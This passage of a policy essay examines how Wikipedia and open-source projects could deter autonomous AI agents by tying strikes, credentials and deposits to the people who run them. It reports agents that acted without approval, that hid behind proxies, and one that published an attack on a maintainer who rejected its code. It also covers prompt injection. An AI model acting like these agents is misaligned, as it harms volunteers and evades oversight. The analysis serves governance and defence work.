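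Wikipedia sanctioned the account, but Jacobs himself does not appear to have been penalized. Volunteers spent time on the articles and on a long talk-page dispute, while the press published Jacobs's name. He called the block an overreaction. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports that he had stopped monitoring the agent closely after its first few edits and found some of its articles quite strange.

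Wikipedia's debate about agents had begun in mid-February, before the case, but the case was still recent when editors adopted the March guideline. Lebleu told Adair that the guideline dealt with growing problems caused by both people and agents. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. TomWikiAssist had been easy to block because it disclosed that it was an agent. According to ForkLog, Lebleu considered Wikipedia lucky that TomWikiAssist had operated openly, because other agents have a reason to hide what they are.

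### The agent that attacked a maintainer

On 9 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request in matplotlib. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential speed improvement for an issue labelled as a good first task. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the issue was open only to human contributors. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request two days later under matplotlib's existing ban on agents.

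The account replied with a link to a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of protecting his territory. An extract from the post in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argues that he closed the pull request for a reason other than a fault in the code.

Ars Technica then covered the attack and attributed statements to Shambaugh that he had never made. Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations, and that it made some up because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI tools. Ars Technica withdrew the article.

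Manita and Amari record that matplotlib closed the pull request, but they mention no penalty for whoever ran the agent. Shambaugh bore most of the burden, and volunteers had to clean up after the agent by hand in several repositories. Within three days of its first pull request, the same account had opened another in SymPy, a mathematics library, where contributors recognised it and rejected the work.

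SymPy had adopted an AI policy only weeks before, but the policy was written on the assumption that a person would be using the tool and would be responsible for the result. Manita proposed adding a rule for autonomous agents and a checkbox for submitters to confirm that a person had verified the work. SymPy closed the proposed change in March without adopting it, and the issue was still open on 7 May.

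A person may have prompted the attack. 404 Media refers to an "alleged AI agent" and warns that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people pretending to be AI. Such attacks make enforcement harder on volunteers, whoever prompts them. If maintainers start to expect them, some will avoid closing an agent's pull request under their own name, and fewer violations will lead to a penalty.

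### What project policies leave open

Manita and Amari scored the AI policies of six organisations from 0 to 5 on several dimensions. A score of 4 means a rule is mandatory and explicitly covers autonomous agents, and a 5 means it also includes a way to verify or enforce compliance.

| Organisation | Who is responsible | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | 4 | 5 |
| LLVM | 4 | 3 |
| OpenInfra | 3 | 2 |
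| SymPy | 2 | 2 |
| Apache Software Foundation | 2 | 2 |
| Linux Foundation | 2 | 1 |

Only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly cover autonomous agents. The other four make "the contributor" responsible without explaining who that is if no person approved the submission. This gap is probably common, since only 26 of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues found disallow autonomous agents.

Matplotlib scored 5 for enforcement and SymPy scored 2, but they responded similarly in the one incident that tested both policies. Both projects rejected the agent's pull request, and neither is known to have penalised its operator. Manita and Amari warn that their scores can't show whether a stronger policy would have prevented an incident. The scores also need independent replication, and Manita had campaigned for SymPy to adopt the rule it was missing.

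None of the six policies provides a systematic way to undo an agent's actions, and none covers attacks on maintainers who reject a submission. Laws such as the EU's AI Act depend on identifying the person or company that deployed a system, but many open-source contributors are anonymous.

### What deterrence requires of its target

A penalty can deter a target only if the target learns of it and remembers it when making its next decision. The target must also have something it values to lose, and must be unable to escape the loss by starting over. The four possible targets meet these conditions to different degrees.

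| Target | Learns of the penalty | Remembers it | Loses something it values | Cannot start afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | If it reads the rule or a notice | Only if its software keeps a record | No good evidence | No: a new copy can use a new account |
| Operator | Only if they monitor the agent or someone contacts them | Yes | Sometimes, mainly reputation | Often no: accounts are cheap |
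| Maker of the agent software | If complaints reach it | Yes | Users and reputation, but not through one block | Largely yes |
| Model developer | If complaints reach it | Yes | Revenue and reputation, but not through one block | Yes |

#### The agent

TomWikiAssist discussed its block for days afterwards, so it clearly processed the news. To do this, it needed some kind of record, which an operator can edit or delete. Its complaints read like those of someone who has lost something, but a model can write such complaints whether or not it values anything, and Jacobs may have asked for some of them.

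Deterrence in Becker's model requires only weighing gains against losses, not having feelings. An agent with a long task could in principle do that, for instance by checking its work more carefully because a third strike would end the access it needs. But opening a second account or hiding that it is an agent might protect its access with less effort than checking. No published study seems to have tested which of these an agent would do when a venue threatens to block it.

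#### The operator

An operator can remember a penalty and change the agent's instructions, but may not know they need changing. Jacobs learned of the edits only after they were public.

The operator may also lose very little from a ban. In the earlier example, a person needed 10 hours to replace a banned account. An agent can do most of that work itself, so its operator might lose only 10 minutes. At a 3% risk of a strike per submission, the expected loss is 18 seconds, which is too little to justify even a quick look at the submission.

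Reputation is harder to replace. Jacobs holds a senior job under his real name, and the press coverage might deter other operators in his position. It seems to have had little effect on Jacobs himself. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he told Nieman Lab he didn't see the big deal. Professional bodies have more power over their members than software projects have over contributors, because a software project has no licence to take away. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes, though not with certainty, that if agents wrote articles or completed exams for actuaries, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people behind them.

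#### The maker of the agent software

The maker of the agent software can change its default settings. For example, it could have the agent ask for approval before posting publicly. Many operators keep the defaults, so one change could affect thousands of agents. But the maker has no account that Wikipedia or matplotlib could block, and operators can alter the software. Jacobs seems to have changed his agent's code within days.

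To pressure the maker, venues would have to combine their complaints or refuse every agent that runs on its software. Refusing every such agent would also shut out operators who check their agents' work and give every operator a reason to disguise the software they use.

#### The model developer

A model developer has revenue and a reputation that it can't easily replace, and it can train a model to respect a site's rules. But blocking one account has no noticeable effect on the developer, and it may not know what an operator's agent is doing on a particular site.

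Sometimes the developer is also the operator. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents run by OpenAI had attempted unapproved edits, including some meant to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*) writes that the agents also sent millions of automated requests and may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

A company like OpenAI meets all four conditions, but a venue's usual penalties are too small to matter to it. Wikimedia published its findings and called on OpenAI to accept responsibility for preventing such behaviour. Wikimedia also had to pay for the investigation, which it said many other websites could not afford. At a Senate hearing the week before, members of both parties had raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Such liability could cost a developer enough to matter.

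### Telling an agent to leave

A venue may not need to deter an agent if it can instruct the agent directly. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, have written instructions telling autonomous agents to stop and to exclude the project from their targets. The instructions can work without any penalty if the agent reads and follows them.

Suppose that 100 agents find the project, 80 of them open the text, and 90% of those follow its instruction to leave. Then 72 leave before anyone has to review their work, and 28 remain. A ban takes effect only after an agent has submitted something. The instruction also works on new accounts, and an agent that keeps no record between sessions will find the text again on its next visit.

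Instructions for agents are becoming common in software projects. Hora and colleagues searched 2,000 popular repositories and found configuration files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, in 775. They found rules on AI contributions in 34 of those, but they checked only files containing the word "policy", so the true number may be higher.

No published study appears to have measured how often agents obey a request to leave. The known incidents are discouraging, though none involved a text like llama.cpp's. The matplotlib agent submitted its patch despite a rule against agents in the contributing guide, which it may never have opened. TomWikiAssist knew it lacked bot approval. IBTimes UK reports that it defended continuing anyway as a plausible reading of the rules, and that a later post attributed this to a "motivated reasoning failure mode". A model's explanation of its own behaviour may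 be wrong, but a short order to stop would leave less room for interpretation than Wikipedia's bot policy.

These incidents are also a biased sample, because an agent that reads a rule and leaves isn't reported. Manita and Amari propose a better experiment. Researchers would release agents on test repositories with rules of different strengths and measure misbehaviour, maintainers' time and the quality of the work. This would also count the agents that left.

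An operator can tell an agent to ignore the venue's text. The agent might also ignore it without being told to, as a security precaution. Attackers hide commands in web pages to take control of agents, which is called prompt injection, so developers try to make models less likely to follow instructions they come across while working. TomWikiAssist used the same term for the string that the Wikipedia editor had posted. An agent that resists these attacks well may therefore also ignore a legitimate notice, unless its operator has told it to follow each site's rules.

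Instructions work best for agents whose operators do not want to break the rules. They do not stop an operator who wants the agent to carry on, so the venue still needs a penalty that affects such operators.

### Should operators answer for everything their agents do?

Under strict operator liability, the operator is responsible for what the agent submits, even if they were careful or knew nothing about it. They might receive the strike or have to pay for the reviewers' time. Wikipedia already treats a bot's edits as those of the editor responsible for the bot. Hora and colleagues found that 43.4% of the policies they studied make the human contributor accountable, but a contributor who reads and submits a patch is in a different position from someone whose agent submitted one unprompted.

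The main argument for strict liability is that only operators can supervise their agents. They choose what the agent may do, whether it needs approval and when to switch it off, while reviewers see only the result. If a venue had to prove that an operator had been careless, it would need settings and logs that only the operator has. A rule that punished only operators who knew about a violation would be worse, because it would give operators like Jacobs a reason to monitor their agents less.

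Suppose that 60% of an agent's unchecked pull requests are worthless and that each of those takes maintainers 30 minutes to reject. Each submission then takes up an average of 18 minutes of the maintainers' time. If the operator could filter out the worthless ones by spending 10 minutes on each submission, checking would save time overall. An operator who pays nothing for the maintainers' time has no reason to do this. Having to pay for all of it would give the operator a reason to check submissions and to switch off an agent whose work isn't worth the trouble.

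This works only if the project can find the operator. In the example, checking is worthwhile for an operator who expects the project to enforce the penalty at least 56% of the time (10 ÷ 18). If the project can trace only one operator in ten, the expected loss is less than two minutes per submission, so the operator does better by not checking.

The main objection to strict liability is that it may punish people who did not know what their agent was doing. Someone might ask an agent to fix a bug in their own program, and the agent might trace the bug to a library the user has never heard of and open a pull request there. The threat of a strike could not have influenced that user's decision.

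An operator may also have lost control of the agent. Manita and Amari cite a security company's count of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet. Exposure doesn't mean anyone has taken them over, but if an attacker took one over, strict liability would punish the operator, who was the victim. The Wikipedian also points out that an agent might invent its operator's identity, so a venue that relied on what TomWikiAssist wrote about Jacobs could have blamed a stranger.

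Supporters can reply that the volunteers who reviewed the work knew even less about the agent and had no say in whether it ran. Somebody has to bear the burden, and the user at least chose to run the agent. That reply is convincing when a user has switched off a setting that requires approval before anything goes public. It is much weaker when the software posts without approval by default, because the maker could have prevented the problem more easily than thousands of users could. That is a reason to hold the maker liable instead.

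A venue could also vary the penalty with what the operator knew. It could block an agent's account even if the operator was unaware of the problem, because the block prevents further damage and does little harm to an innocent operator. It could reserve personal strikes and demands for payment for operators who let the agent continue after a warning had reached them. But an agent can open hundreds of pull requests before its operator reads the first warning, so the venue would also need to limit how many a new account can open.

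## How could strikes be tied to the people who run agents?

An operator who runs 50 agents on 50 accounts loses very little when a venue bans one account. To deter that operator, the venue has to count strikes against the person or company behind all 50. Several proposals would help venues do this, but most are still drafts or prototypes, and some work only for operators who want to be recognised.

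### Fifty agents and three strikes

Suppose nobody checks the agents' work. As in the earlier example, 10% of submissions contain a detectable fault and reviewers catch 30% of those, so each submission has a 3% risk of a strike. An account reaches its third strike after 100 submissions on average.

| Rule | Unchecked submissions before access ends | Detectable faults | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
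| Three strikes per account | 5,000 | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Three strikes per operator | 100 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The first row assumes that the operator doesn't replace banned accounts. An operator who replaces them never loses access. They could also spread the 5,000 submissions over 2,500 accounts, two on each, so that no account could reach a third strike.

The table also assumes that reviewers judge each submission immediately. If every agent sends ten submissions a day and reviews take two days, the agents send another 1,000 before reviewers find the last fault, which raises the totals to 6,000 and 1,100. Limiting the operator to five open submissions would cut the 1,000 extra submissions to four.

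Counting strikes by operator can penalize careful people who run many agents. At the 0.6% risk per submission from the earlier example, an operator with 50 agents who checks everything would still reach three strikes after about 500 submissions, or ten per agent. The venue could instead ban operators who get eight strikes in 500 submissions. That would ban about 98% of those who never check and 1% of those who always do. But someone who never checks would make about 267 submissions before reaching eight strikes, compared with 100 before reaching three.

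### Five ways to reach the operator

| Remedy | Who issues it | Who checks it | What it reveals | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The company that runs the agent for a user | The site the agent contacts | Which agent it is, and perhaps its past incidents | Blockchain registries have a version |
| Personhood credential | A government or other trusted body | The venue | That a real person holds the account | Early systems, such as British Columbia's Person Credential |
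| Signed traffic | The agent's provider | The site, or a company that screens its traffic | The web address that published the signing key | Yes, though the standard is a draft |
| Machine account | GitHub | GitHub | An account name, and an email address to GitHub | Yes |
| Deposit | The submitter pays it | The venue decides whether to refund it | Nothing about identity, unless the payment does | Small fees and prototypes |

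#### Agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies give each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, its own identifier. The agent would send this identifier with every request to a website. The identifier could link to a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the instance or were created by it. If the agent misbehaved, the site could block it and report the identifier to the company, which could shut the agent down and notify the user.

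Each new session gets a new identifier, so a venue shouldn't count strikes against the identifier. The company would have to count strikes for each customer, or give the venue a code that stays the same for all of a customer's agents. Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings.

Links between agents would help when one agent starts others. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), ordinary access tokens can't provide these links or follow an agent from one site to another. But a user can break a link by copying the instructions into a new session. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an identifier, so they would need a separate service. A stolen identifier could also get an innocent user blamed, so a venue would need other evidence before giving anyone a strike.

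#### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) described a way to count people instead of accounts, much like the certified pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick had suggested. An issuer, such as a government that already gives people tax numbers, gives each person one digital credential. When someone signs up at a venue, their device proves that they hold a valid credential that nobody has used there before. The venue gets a pseudonym that works only on its site. It doesn't learn the person's name, and the issuer doesn't learn where they signed up.

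If the venue bans that person, they can't use the same credential to open another account. They could also link all their agents to the credential, which would show the venue that the agents belong to one person without revealing who it is.

In the 50-agent example, this would limit the operator to about 100 unchecked submissions if the venue accepted credentials from only one issuer. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one has too much power. If the venue accepted four issuers, the operator could get a credential from each and send about 400 unchecked submissions.

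The operator could also pay other people to sign up and hand over their accounts. Fifty such accounts would bring the total back to 5,000. Issuers can make this harder by having credentials expire quickly or by repeating their checks. People who lend a credential also risk losing their own access to the venue.

The privacy protection gives each person a different pseudonym at each venue, and venues can't match the pseudonyms even if they cooperate. Someone banned from one project could therefore join another with a clean record.

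#### Signed traffic and machine accounts

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and signs each request with the matching private key. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then recognise later requests linked to the same web address, and limit or block them. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, already verifies these signatures, according to Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*.

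A valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether the agent is harmless. A related IETF draft describes a card on which an agent could publish its identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, but a dishonest operator could falsify it. An operator can also abandon a blocked address and publish keys at another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

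If a provider signs for all its customers with one address, a software project that blocks that address shuts out everyone who uses the provider's agents. Maintainers see the pull request but not the signed web request behind it, so GitHub would have to check the signature and show them the result.

GitHub's terms of service, which took effect on 27 April 2026, already tie agents to people. A human must create every account. Each person may have one free personal account and one free machine account, which they may use only for automated tasks. The owner is responsible for what the machine account does, even if other people direct it.

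An operator with 50 free accounts breaks GitHub's rules. If they ran all 50 agents through one machine account, counting strikes by account would also count them by operator. But GitHub requires only a valid email address, not a real name, so it may have little evidence that 50 accounts belong to one person. Manita and Amari list identity checks for agents among the problems that no project can solve alone.

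#### Deposits

A deposit works without identifying anyone, because the operator pays for each submission no matter how many accounts they use. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen suggests a deposit of about $100 for each security report. Ideally, reporters who made an honest effort would get it back even if they were wrong.

Suppose an unpromising report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, so it is worth $10 on average to the sender. If each report required a $100 deposit and the sender had a 50% chance of losing it, sending this report would lose $40 on average. An operator with 50 agents and ten open reports for each would also have $50,000 tied up in deposits.

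Deposits give operators much less reason to check their agents' work if reviewers miss most faults. If an operator's time is worth $50 an hour, a two-hour check costs $100. The check lowers the risk of a strike from 3% to 0.6%, so with a $100 deposit it saves only $2.40 on average. The deposit would have to exceed about $4,167 to make the check worthwhile, and few volunteers would pay that much to submit a patch.

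Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, use a model in which paid agents can cheat their customers to show that deposits can also make honest work less attractive. Suppose an agent earns a 10% fee for handling $1,000, but could instead take half the money and spend $100 on a new identity. Honest work would bring in $100 and cheating $400. If tying up a deposit costs the operator 5% of its value, a deposit of about $316 makes the two equally profitable, but reduces the return from honest work to about $84. These figures leave out the effort of doing good work and the future business that a good reputation brings.

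Real examples of fees and deposits are small. HackenProof's *TipRun Smart Contract Audit Contest*, which ended in June 2026, had a $5 submission fee and an identity check. btcpp.dev describes Sats-Stamp, a prototype that takes a small Bitcoin deposit from unknown contributors before their pull request enters the review queue. It returns the deposit unless the pull request is clearly spam. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could put up computing time instead of money, but leaves the details for later.

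Refunds also invite arguments about who made an honest effort. Cohen admits that scammers could set up fake bounty programmes to collect deposits. A reader of his post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would remove an honest venue's incentive to reject good reports but wouldn't stop a scammer.

### Sharing records between venues

Even a venue that can identify operators sees only the submissions they send to it. Suppose the operator in the example sends 50 submissions to each of 100 projects. If each project keeps its own count of the operator's strikes, only about 19 projects will record a third strike. If the projects pool their records, the third strike comes after about 100 submissions in total.

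To tie strikes to the people who run agents, projects need to recognise the same operator everywhere. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes identifiers that work within one organisation's systems from those that work across the internet. A single venue can enforce a ban with an internal identifier, but a record shared between venues needs one that works across the internet.

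Pooling also makes honest errors add up. Someone who sends 20 carefully checked patches to each of 25 projects has less than a 1% chance of getting three strikes from any one project. If the projects pool their records, the chance of reaching three rises to 58%. Projects that share records should therefore raise the limit or judge strikes as a share of submissions.

Vouch, the tool Ghostty uses, lets a project read other projects' lists of trusted and denounced people. Its documentation shows that an entry needs only a username. A reason is optional, and there is no separate field for evidence or an expiry date. A mistaken or spiteful entry could therefore spread to many projects. The first project can delete the entry, but anyone who copied the list would have to delete it from their copy too, or a beginner could remain shut out for years over one careless patch.

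Projects also have different rules, so one that forbids all AI code might denounce someone for a patch they had checked line by line, even though a project that allows AI would have no reason to exclude them. rosslazer combined Vouch lists into one score, giving more weight to trust from popular projects, and planned to let others use the scores to approve contributors automatically. But a popular project doesn't necessarily judge people carefully. It would be fairer to share a link to the submission, the rule it broke, the date and the result of any appeal, so that each project could decide whether the violation matters.

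Operators can also fill a shared record with false ratings. Since January 2026, registries on the Ethereum blockchain have stored agents' identities and feedback under a proposed standard called ERC-8004. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains, which found that more than 98% of feedback records contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Ethereum, the study flagged 73.5% of reviewers as possible members of coordinated campaigns, based on who had first funded their accounts. Removing those reviewers' feedback would leave 15.8% of rated agents with no feedback. On another blockchain, Base, the study flagged 90.6% of reviewers, and removing their feedback would leave 86.8% of rated agents with none. An operator with 50 accounts could similarly use them to vouch for one another or to denounce a rival.

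Data-protection law may limit these lists too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats a username as personal data if someone can trace it to a person. Where the law applies, whoever runs the list needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse. They must keep entries accurate and delete those they no longer need. People can ask to see their entries and have mistakes corrected. A permanent list that gives no reasons for its entries would probably have trouble meeting these requirements, and volunteers who publish one may not realise that the law applies to them.

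### Probation for agents

A venue could let an operator's agents keep submitting if a person approves each submission, instead of banning the operator. A checkbox is weak evidence of approval because an agent can tick it. A personhood credential could show that a person took part, but not that they read the work. Manita and Amari note a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some systems without defining what separates meaningful oversight from rubber-stamping. Maintainers could ask the operator a specific question about the change, though the operator could have the agent answer it.

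A low cap on open submissions is easier to enforce. For example, an operator could start with one open submission and be allowed one more for every five that maintainers accept. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says maintainers can already limit the activity of certain users temporarily, which is a simple way to do part of this.

An operator could raise its cap on open submissions by having agents fix spelling mistakes, then use the higher cap to submit unchecked code. Gatta and colleagues describe the same problem in paid markets, where a good reputation gives an agent more to lose but also more business to exploit. The cap should therefore have a maximum. A new strike should also return the operator to one open submission, since in Gatta and colleagues' model, losing the whole track record is a stronger penalty than a lower score.

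A short period without strikes is weak evidence that an operator checks their agent's output. An operator who never checks has a 54% chance of making 20 submissions without a strike, and that chance doesn't fall below 5% until 99 submissions. If reviewers catch every detectable fault during probation, it falls below 5% after 29. Such review takes time, so probation makes sense only for operators whose good work is worth the effort.

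#### Should a new model clear the record?

An operator might argue that old strikes are not evidence about a new model. Chan and colleagues recommend that a system get a new identifier when its underlying model changes, and that a fine-tuned system (one with extra training) keep a link to the original. A new identifier makes sense for predicting errors, because a different model may make fewer of them.

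It would be better to keep an operator's strikes until they expire, even if the agent's model or prompt changes, because the operator who failed to check the work is still the same person. If any such change cleared the record, an operator could change one word of the prompt after every second strike and never be banned. Venues usually can't see the prompt or confirm which model an agent uses. Operators who have made a real change could ask for an earlier trial under close review.

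A good record shouldn't carry over completely either, since a new model may be worse. A venue could briefly lower the cap after a change, but a large reduction would give operators a reason not to report changes.

### What honest contributors would give up

Some contributors use pseudonyms because an employer or government might punish them for what they publish. Adler and colleagues warn that people may speak less freely if they merely fear that a credential could reveal who they are. Agent identifiers carry a more direct risk. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activity could help identify its user, and that a government could force the company to name that user.

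Credentials also give their issuers power. An issuer that refuses someone a credential could shut them out of every venue that relies on it, and a hostile government could do this to dissidents. Having several issuers reduces this danger but also lets dishonest operators get more identities.

A $100 deposit would cost a careful contributor only about 60 cents per submission on average, but they would need $100 up front. browyhq's *AI slop killed the open-source bug bounty* argues that even a deposit of about $20 would keep out hobbyists who are just starting. Credentials based on official documents would exclude the roughly 850 million people who have none. Venues could instead let established contributors vouch for newcomers, though this favours people with contacts.

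Operators can avoid the rules for agents by running an agent through a personal account, without an identifier or a signature, and presenting its work as their own. Adler and colleagues expect agents without a credential to look suspicious, because trustworthy operators would have a reason to show one. That suspicion won't help much while most honest people have no credential either.

If strikes count against the person, it doesn't matter whether an agent did the work. But to cover operators who hide their agents, a venue would have to ask everyone for a credential or a deposit, even people who have never used an agent. With that requirement, a small project that gets only a few bad pull requests a month would probably lose more good contributors than bad ones.
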